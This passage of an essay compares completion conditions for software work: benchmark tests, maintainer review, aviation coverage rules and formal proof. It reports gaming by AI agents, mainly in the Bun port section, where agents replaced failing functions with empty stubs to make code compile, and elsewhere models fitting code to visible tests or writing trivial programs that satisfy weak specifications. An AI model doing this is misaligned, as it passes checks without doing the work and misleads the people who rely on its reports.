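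OpenAI attributes this to the tests' original purpose. The developers wrote them to check one particular change, often after long discussion with the people who would merge it. They had no reason to make the tests accept someone else's different solution.

For someone using tests as a completion condition, unfair rejection may be less of a problem than these figures suggest, because an ordinary coding agent can usually see the tests and would have quickly found `get_annotation`. But seeing the tests makes it easier for the agent to fit the code to them, deliberately or not.

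### Tests that accept wrong work

An audit that starts from failed attempts will tend to miss tests that are too easy, because an incomplete patch that passes looks like an ordinary success. OpenAI did look for weak tests in SWE-bench Pro, and the two kinds of reviewer differed most over them. Engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. Both figures include only faults in tasks that the first filter had flagged.

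The more direct method is to retest patches that have passed. *UTBoost* (2025) presents a tool that generates additional tests for SWE-bench problems. It found 36 problems whose original tests were insufficient. The new tests showed that 92 of 584 previously passing patches (15.7%) from SWE-bench Verified were wrong, as were 170 of 599 (28.4%) from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original benchmark. More than four-fifths of the wrong patches in each set came from Django and SymPy, so weak tests seem to be concentrated in a few projects.

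*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found a simpler fault in the benchmark, which did not run test files that the human change had left unmodified. A patch could therefore break behavior that an existing test covered and still count as a success, which led to substantial overestimates of what agents could do. Running the whole existing suite fixes this without requiring new tests.

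The same study introduced PatchDiff, which uses differential testing to generate tests on which an agent's patch and the human patch behave differently. The human patch is only a partial oracle, because a difference doesn't prove that the agent's patch is wrong. For example, if an issue report doesn't specify whether an empty file should cause an error or an empty result, the human chose one and the agent may reasonably have chosen the other. The researchers therefore had to investigate whether the patches that behaved differently were correct. They recommend paying more attention to changes that agents make beyond those the fix needs.

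Stronger tests can also reject patches unfairly. A test based on how the human patch treats the empty file will reject every agent that made the other choice. Better tests check something the report asks for, and deciding what it asks for takes judgement.

### What maintainers would merge

A patch that behaves correctly may still fall short of a project's standards for finished work. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has compared test results with human review twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its patches passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then examined 15 patches by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes.

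Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four had a fault in its core functionality that the tests had missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch usable, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do each task from the start. These are rough guesses about very few patches, by people who did not maintain the projects, but they suggest that the agent had done a useful part of the work.

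METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used more patches and better-placed judges. (A PR is a pull request, and "main" is the shared version of the code.) According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the researchers were Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. They recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, who reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

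The researchers also submitted 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers, who served as the human oracle, accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

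The reasons for rejection included failure to resolve the reported problem, damage to other code, and poor code quality. Only some of these rejections involve tests that accepted incorrect behaviour. A patch that computes the right answer in a clumsy way meets the specification but not the project's standards for finished work. Those standards often belong in a definition of done, although a project may not have written them all down.

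METR doesn't claim that agents can't produce acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, whereas the people who fixed Django's date bug revised their work several times. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

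METR also checked for unfair rejections by having maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests. The patches covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI had selected problems that o3 often failed, and its audit counted faulty tests whether or not they had affected a particular patch. With only 27 problems, METR's result is also statistically compatible with a rate of nearly one in five.

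These studies support using tests to reject bad patches more than using them to approve good ones. A failed test is usually a reason to look again, at least when the agent can read the test and dispute it. But a bad patch can pass if the test suite is too weak, and the code's maintainers may not accept a patch that passes.

### Porting Bun with the old program as the oracle

Tests can do much more when a good version of the program already exists. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a large program for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner had written Bun in Zig, which leaves much of the work of releasing memory to the programmer, and Bun had many crashes and memory leaks as a result. Rust rules out many of the mistakes that cause such problems before a program runs.

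Sumner wanted the new version to behave like the old one, which gave the agents a far more definite task than most. Bun already had a test suite, written in TypeScript. The tests use Bun from the outside, so they could check the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. On one version of Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks.

The old source code served as another oracle. For each of the 1,448 Zig files, one agent wrote a Rust equivalent and two others looked for differences in behaviour. Sumner compared parts of the two versions himself. The agents ran on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, with about 64 working at once at peak. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at ordinary prices.

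The agents sometimes pursued an intermediate goal in a way Sumner did not intend. When he asked them to get the code to compile, or translate into a runnable program, they began replacing functions that caused errors with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed long excuses, and the agents stopped doing this. The full test suite would presumably have exposed many of the empty functions later, but nobody could run it at that stage.

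Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, after the whole test suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

Users and developers later found 19 regressions, or things that worked in the old version but not in the new one. The team has fixed them all. Most arose where code looked the same in both languages but worked differently. In one case, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. The compiler removes the Rust equivalent from the version that users receive, so that version never added the file. As a result, some web projects failed to update properly during development, although the version for Bun's own developers worked.

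An agent had also left a temporary value of 64 in a calculation where the old code used a larger number. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The new version also crashed on a certain kind of text if it had an odd number of bytes, where the old one had ignored the last byte. A more minor regression added a stray "r" to the names of packages in a list.

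The count of nineteen regressions, which seems low for a change that added about a million lines, includes only those that people had noticed. The test suite had more than a million checks, but none covered text of that odd length or a project with that many filenames. After the merge, the team also began continuously running Bun's parsers, which read files in various formats, on generated inputs. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes.

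The old version wasn't a perfect oracle either. Sumner lists 128 bugs in it that the new version fixes, and a strict comparison would have counted each fix as a difference. One existing test failed because of an improvement. It checked that Bun gave an error message when reading a file with 25,000 tables nested inside one another, but the Rust version used less memory for this kind of work and read the file without error.

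Almost all of this comes from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, the company that owns Bun and made the model. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Claude Code, which runs on a very large number of computers, contains the Rust version. This is some evidence that the port works in ordinary use, because serious faults would have been hard to hide, but it doesn't show how many errors remain.

The suite also couldn't show whether the port had achieved its purpose. Sumner wanted fewer crashes and memory leaks, and a program that behaved exactly like the old one would have kept them all. The evidence for an improvement comes from separate measurements. When he packaged the same project 2,000 times in a row, the old version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. Part of that reduction came from better leak-finding tools, which the team introduced alongside the port.

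## Requirements-based testing and code coverage in aviation software

Bun's test suite made more than a million checks, but none used the kind of text that crashed the new version. Aviation engineers try to find such gaps before an aircraft flies. They write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests ran. Most follow DO-178C, a document on airborne software. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* dates the current version to 2011.

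DO-178C is technically voluntary. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one. A developer who chooses it should meet every objective that applies to their software.

### From the severity of a failure to the evidence

A safety assessment, separate from the software work, determines how bad the consequences would be if a function failed, and that severity sets the software's assurance level. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, and Level D is for software that could cause only a minor one. Level E has no objectives.

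The software team receives its requirements from the engineers responsible for the whole system. It turns them into high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do, and then usually into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. The team also records *traceability*, the links between each requirement and its code and tests. Engineers can use these links to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and functions in the code that nobody asked for.

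Some code has no obvious parent requirement because a design choice raised a new question, such as how deep Swartout and Balzer's stack can get. Engineers record the answer as a *derived requirement*, test it like any other, and send it to the safety assessors, who may see a hazard the programmers missed.

For the more critical levels, DO-178C also requires *independence*, meaning that someone other than the person who produced an item checks it. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C, lists ten such checks for Level B, not counting those on test coverage. One is whether the code complies with the low-level requirements. A second reader may catch a misreading that the programmer put into both the code and its test.

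The amount of testing evidence also rises with the level. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, give these objectives for the previous version, DO-178B, which the 2011 version updated rather than replaced:

| Level | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|
| D | Every high-level requirement |
| C | Also every low-level requirement and every statement in the code |
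| B | Also both outcomes of every decision |
| A | Also the separate effect of every condition within a decision |

### Statements, decisions and conditions

*Structural coverage* measures how much of a program's code or decision logic a set of tests has exercised. The weakest common form is *statement coverage*, which is complete when the tests have run every statement at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues show how little this can mean with two lines of code:

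- If x > 1 and y = 0, divide z by x.
- If z = 2 or y > 1, add 1 to z.

A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs both calculations. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the same test would still run both and give the same answer.

*Decision coverage* requires tests to make every decision come out true at least once and false at least once. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, such as "x > 1 and y = 0", and a condition is one of its basic parts, such as "y = 0". For the decision "A or B", a test with A true and B false and another with both false achieve decision coverage, but both tests would also pass if the programmer had forgotten B.

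*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) closes that gap. The tests must make every decision and every condition both true and false, and must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. (The full definition also requires the tests to use every entry and exit point in the program.)

Engineers use these measures to check the tests rather than to write them. If the requirements-based tests leave some code unexercised, a test or a requirement may be missing. The code may also be useless, or there for a configuration that this aircraft doesn't use. When a test is missing, the engineer is supposed to write it from the requirement. Someone who writes it from the code can easily accept the program's behavior as correct, and can't notice a requirement that the code doesn't implement.

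### MC/DC for "A and (B or C)"

Suppose that software extends the ground spoilers when the pilots have armed them (A) and either both main landing gears carry the aircraft's weight (B) or the wheels on both sides are turning fast (C). This is a simplified version of the logic on the Warsaw aircraft. The decision is "A and (B or C)", and four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | A: armed | B: weight on both gears | C: wheels turning fast | Should the spoilers extend? |
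|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A but give different answers, so they show that A affects the result. TTF and TFF do the same for B, and TFF and TFT for C. If a programmer had left out C, the spoilers would stay retracted in TFT and the test would fail.

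Testing every combination would take only eight tests here, but the number doubles with each added condition, while the minimum for MC/DC normally rises by one. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the expressions in five airborne units from 1995. About 81% of the 20,256 expressions had one condition, but two of them had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

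Coverage analysis can expose a mistake even when every test passes. In another of the tutorial's examples, the requirement is that A is true and exactly one of B and C is true, but the programmer types B in place of A. Four tests that would achieve MC/DC on the correct code all pass, but they leave a gap in the coverage of the faulty code. An engineer who uses the requirement to write a test for the gap might try A true, B false and C true. The result should be true, but the program returns false.

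The spoiler logic shows that this doesn't always work. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", all four tests in the table still pass. They also achieve MC/DC on the wrong code, so the analysis reports no gap. The spoilers would extend whenever the wheels turned fast, even if the pilots had not armed them. A test with A false and C true would catch this, but MC/DC doesn't require one.

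The result also depends on how the programmer divides the logic between lines of code. Suppose one line calculates "B or C" and the next combines the answer with A. Hayhurst and colleagues show that three tests can then achieve MC/DC for each line separately. In this example TTF, FFT and TFF would be enough, although none of them shows that fast wheels can make the spoilers extend.

MC/DC can also miss a wrong numerical limit. If a warning should come on above 2,500 feet, tests at 25 and 32,000 feet satisfy MC/DC but would still pass if the program used 10,000 feet. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing at the limit and just above and below it. Similarly, tests with the years 37 and 94 would have taken both branches of Django's old date rule without revealing the error.

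### Requirements that nobody wrote

Better tests could catch all of those mistakes, because the requirement specifies the correct result. Coverage has a more fundamental limit when there is no requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues describe two ways to write software that monitors a stop light. One version reads the red lamp, and the other reports red when neither the green nor the yellow lamp is on. They treat the two as equivalent, which is true as long as exactly one lamp is lit.

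Tests with a red, a green and a yellow light all pass on the second version and achieve full MC/DC. If the power fails and all the lamps go out, the second version reports a red light and the first doesn't, and nobody has written down which is right. More coverage can't expose the problem, because a dark signal gives the second version the same inputs as a red one, which the tests already cover.

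Tests of the invoice export could likewise run every line without revealing that it lacked a check on sales clerks' access.

A test can pass even when it reproduces the dangerous situation. The Warsaw aircraft spent about nine seconds with only its right gear on the runway, which corresponds to test TFF in the simplified spoiler logic. The specification requires the spoilers to stay retracted in that case, so the test passes when they do.

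### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Under DO-178C, engineers use coverage to look for omissions in tests they have already written from requirements. Many other software teams use it as a general sign of test quality. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested that use on five Java systems, with 31,000 test suites according to *Silent Success* (2026). They judged the suites by how well they detected *mutants*, copies of a program with small deliberate faults.

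It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021) quotes the main findings of Inozemtseva and Holmes. Test suites with higher coverage generally detected more faults, with a moderate to high correlation, but larger suites also tend to have higher coverage. Among suites of the same size, the correlation typically fell to between low and moderate. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that it isn't generally safe to assume that coverage indicates effectiveness.

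*Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite* (2015), by a researcher who works on mutation testing, objects to the weight given to the second result, because coverage was strongly related to fault detection before the adjustment for suite size. The adjusted figure is right for choosing between two suites of the same size. But a developer who raises coverage by adding tests also enlarges the suite, so comparing equally large suites leaves out much of the benefit. Holmes later joined Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) in re-examining how researchers should treat suite size.

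*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) points out that developers usually have one suite and want to know whether it is good, whereas researchers often compare many suites for one program. It used suites from a large set of open-source projects and found that statement coverage predicted the detection of mutants better than more elaborate measures did. These mutants were still artificial faults.

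Results since then have varied. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises a study by Kochhar and colleagues of the development history of two large systems, which found a moderate correlation in one and a strong correlation in the other. It also describes work by Chekam and colleagues in which fault detection improved significantly only once coverage was already high. The latter finding gives some support to aviation's requirement for complete coverage.

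Tests written by language models are harder to judge by their coverage. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.11 between line coverage and the detection of mutants. Nearly all the suites had coverage close to 100%, so coverage could hardly distinguish good suites from bad ones. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their* (2026), coverage had a weak to moderate correlation with the detection of real bugs. The correlation was stronger when the researchers compared whole models, so coverage may be more useful for choosing a model than for trusting one of its test suites.

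None of these studies reproduces the aviation procedure, in which engineers write tests from reviewed requirements and then have to explain every gap in coverage. The studies provide evidence against treating a high coverage percentage as proof of good tests, but much less evidence about whether it is worthwhile to investigate the few per cent of code left uncovered.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that everyone on board both planes died. Both planes had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

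The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, took part in the investigations. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), concerns what Boeing and the FAA assumed in the original safety assessments about how pilots would recognise and respond to MCAS activating when it shouldn't. The crews in both accidents faced several alarms and alerts at once, and NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said they had not responded as assumed. According to AINonline's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how multiple alerts might affect pilots.

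In Jackson's formula, the assumption about pilots belongs in E, as does the assumption that the sensor reading was correct. Letting MCAS act on a single sensor was a mistake in the requirements. A coding error would be a departure from the specification, such as pushing the nose down when the specification said not to. The NTSB report isn't a review of the code and can't rule out such an error, but the accidents can be explained without one. A program that correctly followed a rule to lower the nose whenever that sensor gave a high reading would also lower it when the reading was false. A test that supplied a high reading and checked for the nose-down command would pass.

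Holloway and Graydon explain why DO-178C offers little protection against unsafe requirements. Its objectives concern whether the software correctly implements the requirements it is given. If those requirements overlook a dangerous state, or even call for one, a team can follow the guidance faithfully and still produce unsafe software. The safety assessment is supposed to prevent this. It also determines the assurance level, so an error in the assessment can also reduce how much the software is checked.

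Aircraft software still needs these tests, because good requirements don't ensure that the code meets them. But after the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB examined how regulators approve designs and made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked for better methods of validating assumptions about pilots, which another coverage measure would not have provided.

### What the regime costs and what it needs

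Good figures for the cost of this work are hard to find. In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report a survey in which many aviation software developers considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. These are practitioners' opinions, and they don't separate the cost of MC/DC from the cost of writing good requirements and tests.

Part of the expense comes from measuring coverage, which usually means adding instructions that record which code has run. These can change the program's timing or memory use, so engineers may have to rerun the tests on the original program and compare the results. Compiling source code into machine instructions can also add logic that the programmer never wrote. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement might cover 75% or less of the resulting machine-level statements.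 For Level A, engineers have to verify any added logic that they can't trace to the source.

The arrangement works best when someone other than the programmers supplies the requirements and the programmers can test each one. It also needs safety engineers to review derived requirements and a regulator who can refuse approval. The FAA approves software only as part of a particular product. Holloway and Graydon think this may be wise, because they found it hard to judge from the objectives alone whether the evidence would be sufficient.

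They warn that DO-178C alone would not be enough for communities where developers normally create their own requirements. A coding agent working from a one-line request is in much the same position. It might write the requirement, the code and the tests, link them together and report full MC/DC without anyone having checked the requirement.

It is also hard to know which parts of the regime are worth copying. When the committee behind DO-178C tried to explain the standard's objectives, members generally agreed that nearly all were necessary but often disagreed about why. A team that copies the coverage targets but not the independent safety assessment may be omitting the more useful part.

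### Machine-learned components

Most of this regime relies on engineers being able to trace a requirement to particular lines of code. They can't do this in the usual way for a neural network that recognises runways, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. The code that performs the calculations may be short and run in almost the same way for every image. One test image could then execute every statement, even if the network failed to recognise runways in other images.

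The main difficulty with a trained network seems to be that engineers can't find a line of code that implements "recognise a runway in fog" and check whether it is right. EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, but a network with fixed weights can give the same output every time it receives the same image, and the difficulty remains.

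EUROCAE and its US counterpart SAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. The committee's first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), concluded that existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. A taxonomy of terms followed in December 2024.

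The proposed standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has taken longer. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. An undated EUROCAE page lists ED-324 as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026. Either date would be about seven years after the committee began work. Publication alone wouldn't make the standard an accepted route to approval, since regulators decide that separately, as the FAA did for DO-178C.

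Engineers can trace and test ordinary airborne software written by a coding agent in the same way as software written by a person. A different problem arises if the agent also takes over the checking. Holloway and Graydon quote DO-178C's requirement that a tool replacing part of the process provide confidence "at least equivalent" to what the replaced work would have given. For an agent that reviews code, someone would have to show how often it misses faults that a human reviewer would have found.

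## Formal specification and proof as a completion condition

A *proof checker*, an older kind of tool, comes closer to the confidence that DO-178C requires than an AI reviewer does, because it is hard to show how often an AI reviewer misses faults. A proof checker rejects a mathematical argument if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so it should accept a bad argument only if the checker itself is faulty. Using one on a program first requires a *formal specification*, which states what the program must do in a mathematical language so that a computer can check the program against it. The work is finished when the checker accepts a proof that the program meets the specification on every permitted input, including inputs that nobody would have thought to test.

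### A formal specification for sorting

Suppose a program takes a list a of whole numbers and returns a list b. In a formal specification, the two rules for sorting become these clauses:

- Order: b[i] ≤ b[i + 1] for every position i except the last.
- Permutation: count(v, b) = count(v, a) for every number v, where count gives the number of times v occurs in a list.

Without the permutation clause, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The order clause applies only to neighbouring pairs, and an empty list has none, so the clause is *vacuously true*. The proof takes one line, and the checker correctly accepts it.

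Weaker versions of the permutation clause leave smaller gaps. If it required only that b be as long as a, the program could turn 3, 1, 2, 1 into four zeros. If it required only that the same values appear in both lists, the program could return 1, 2, 3 and lose one of the 1s.

Insertion sort can be proved to satisfy both clauses. It takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into a growing output list, just before the first item that is at least as large. Everything ahead of the new number is smaller and the next item is no smaller, so the list stays in order. The insertion also adds one copy of the new number and leaves every other count unchanged. The empty starting list is in order and has the right counts for the zero numbers handled so far. Since every insertion preserves both facts, they still hold after the last one, however long the input is. This form of argument, called induction,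 lets a short proof cover infinitely many inputs, while four passing tests left almost all the leap years unchecked.

Tools divide the work differently. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes the clauses next to the code and the verifier searches for the proof, often with hints. In Lean, a *proof assistant*, a person or an AI system supplies the steps and the computer checks them. Lean allows an author to fill a gap temporarily with the word `sorry`, so a completion check must confirm that the file compiles and that no `sorry` remains.

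Even a correct specification can leave out things people care about. A program that tries every ordering until it finds the right one satisfies both clauses, but at a billion orderings a second it could take 77 years to sort 20 numbers. Similar clauses for sorting invoices by customer allow each customer's invoices to appear in any order, although an accountant would probably want them by date.

### A railway, a kernel and a compiler

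Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Its builders wrote the safety-critical software using the B method, which starts from an abstract formal description and turns it into code through a series of more detailed versions. At each stage, engineers prove that the new version still does what the previous one required. The software came to about 86,000 lines of Ada code, supported by nearly 28,000 small proofs. The developers reported that neither later testing nor operating the line had revealed a bug in it.

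An operating system's kernel controls access to memory and devices. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that the code of one kernel, seL4, behaves as its formal specification requires. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly two person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The team assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code worked correctly.

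The best independent test of a large proof concerns CompCert, a compiler that turns C programs into machine code. Its developers proved that the machine code behaves as the C program does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr published the results of differential testing, in which they ran randomly generated programs through many compilers and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. CompCert also produced wrong code, but only because of faults in parts that the proof didn't cover. They then tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. Because outsiders applied the same method to verified and unverified compilers, their result is stronger evidence than a developer's report that no bugs have appeared.

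### Model checking a design at Amazon

The proofs for seL4 and CompCert are about code, but *model checking* is often used on a design before the code is written. An engineer describes the states the system can be in and the steps it can take. A program then explores every state those steps can reach and reports any that breaks a stated rule, with the path that led to it.

Suppose a server regularly saves a snapshot of its data, and the rule is that a complete snapshot must always exist. The design deletes the old snapshot and then writes the new one, and the server may crash between any two steps. The model checker quickly finds the sequence "delete, crash", which leaves no snapshot. If the engineer reverses the order, the checker finds no violation, but this doesn't show that the programmers later wrote the steps in the right order. The checker can usually search only a small version of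 the system, with perhaps three servers, so it could also miss a fault that requires four.

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers there have checked designs since 2011 using a language called TLA+. In one database service, the checker found a fault that could lose customers' data. The shortest path to the fault had 35 steps, a sequence that a tester would be very unlikely to try. New users of the language typically got useful results within two or three weeks, far less effort than seL4 required. The published version of the article, quoted in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Wadler, 2019), adds that the engineers could quickly find out whether "even deep changes are safe". These are the engineers' own reports, with no comparison group. The engineers also acknowledge that the method didn't help with another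 serious problem, in which the whole system becomes very slow even though every part follows its logic.

Intel has used the same language for processor designs. According to an account in the TLA⁺ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺*, only one bug of a certain class reached the finished chips in the areas that engineers had checked. They missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain other parts of the chip. In Jackson's formula, that claim belongs in E, the domain assumptions, and the checking was reliable only if the claim was true.

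### Where verified systems still fail

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for similar failures in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, and each came with a machine-checked proof. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
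|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible software libraries could make IronFleet's tool approve incorrect programs |
| Protocols for coordinating the servers | 0 | None |

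IronFleet's specification had a gap like the missing clause in the sorting example. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a request to add one to a counter might add two. IronFleet's code recognised duplicates and ignored them, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and didn't consider this protection part of the guarantee they were proving, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whether this was a bug depends on what users expected, but a program that counted requests twice would have met the completion condition.

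Chapar's specification bug was a simple mistake in a check on a sample program. The program uploaded a photo and then a post announcing it, and the check was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see the post could also see the photo. Instead, it looked at the post twice and never at the photo, so it always succeeded.

One of the 11 failures in the table's first row involved a function from verified code. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed another server that was helping the first catch up. The proof had assumed unlimited memory.

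The most encouraging result in the table is that Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. They spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for these bugs, which they knew to be common in mature unverified systems. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, objected that a fair comparison would give the same resources to other techniques and see which produced the most reliable software. That is a good objection to the claim that proof is the best use of money, but it doesn't affect the finding about where the bugs were.

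Fonseca and colleagues also suggest testing a specification with mutants, which are deliberately broken copies of the program. If the verifier approves a mutant, the specification may lack a clause. For example, if a sorting specification doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, this test would soon produce a mutant that loses numbers and still passes.

### Verified code written by AI systems

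Most projects could not justify twenty person-years of work on one small kernel, so it matters whether AI systems can write the proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for a program with a proof that it was correct. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. On an older Dafny benchmark, where the program already exists and the model only has to get it through the verifier, the best single model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% by the time of the study.

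The Lean tasks included two benchmarks, *VERINA* (2025) and *CLEVER* (2025), that also test whether models can write specifications. When given the specifications, the nine models together solved 25% of the VERINA tasks and 8% of the 161 in CLEVER. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran newer models on CLEVER as agents that could use Lean while they worked. The best agent wrote programs and proved them correct for 105 of the 161 tasks, or 65%. The extra time and tools probably account for part of the increase.

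A successful proof is weak evidence that the specification is good. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of solved tasks by hand and judged that about 9% had overly weak specifications and another 15% were poor translations from another language. When a specification was weak enough to allow a trivial program, the models often wrote one, and the researchers regarded these programs as correct solutions to the wrong task.

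CLEVER judges specifications more strictly. A model reads an English description of a function, writes a formal specification, and must then prove that the specification is equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person. In the original tests, the best systems completed the whole process, including writing the program, for only one of the 161 tasks. Sosso and colleagues found that much of the difficulty came from the references, 80 of which they judged faulty. CLEVER's creators accepted all of their findings.

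Of the 80 faulty reference specifications, 48 misused Lean by mistake. The most common error was to write "P and Q" where the writer meant "if P, then Q". For a function that finds the largest number in a list, this would turn "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number" into "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest number". No program can satisfy that for an empty list. Other references were too weak, and each agent proved between 24 and 34 programs correct against faulty references. People who knew formal methods well enough to build a benchmark still wrote many wrong specifications for short, familiar functions, and a successful proof often did not reveal the mistake.

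The agents' specifications seem to be better than the reference ones. Over several attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote at least one specification that it judged a fair reading of the English for 159 of the 161 tasks. For 151 of the 157 tasks that were possible, it also wrote a program and proved that the program met such a specification. However, the agents judged fairness themselves. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable, but the CLEVER team reviewed only the verdicts about its own benchmark. The tasks are single functions adapted from a well-known set published in 2021, which most models have probably seen in training.

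In 13 tasks, the agents disagreed with a sound reference because they had read the English description in a different but equally defensible way, most often at the edge of the range of allowed inputs. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of the 105 tasks where it had not yet matched the reference in the guided run. It wrote 290 specifications, of which 15 matched. The low number is unsurprising because most of the remaining references were faulty, but even among tasks with sound references the exercise added only four matches.

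Proof can also be too demanding as a completion condition. One CLEVER task involves the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even and turns it from n into 3n + 1 if it is odd, repeating until the result is 1. A programmer can write this in minutes, and it works for every number anyone has tried. But no one has proved that the sequence always reaches 1, so no one can prove that the program always finishes. An agent whose only completion condition was a proof would have to solve this open problem before it could deliver the program.

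### OpenAI's mathematics, with and without a checker

Mathematicians also choose between reading a proof and having a machine check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version.

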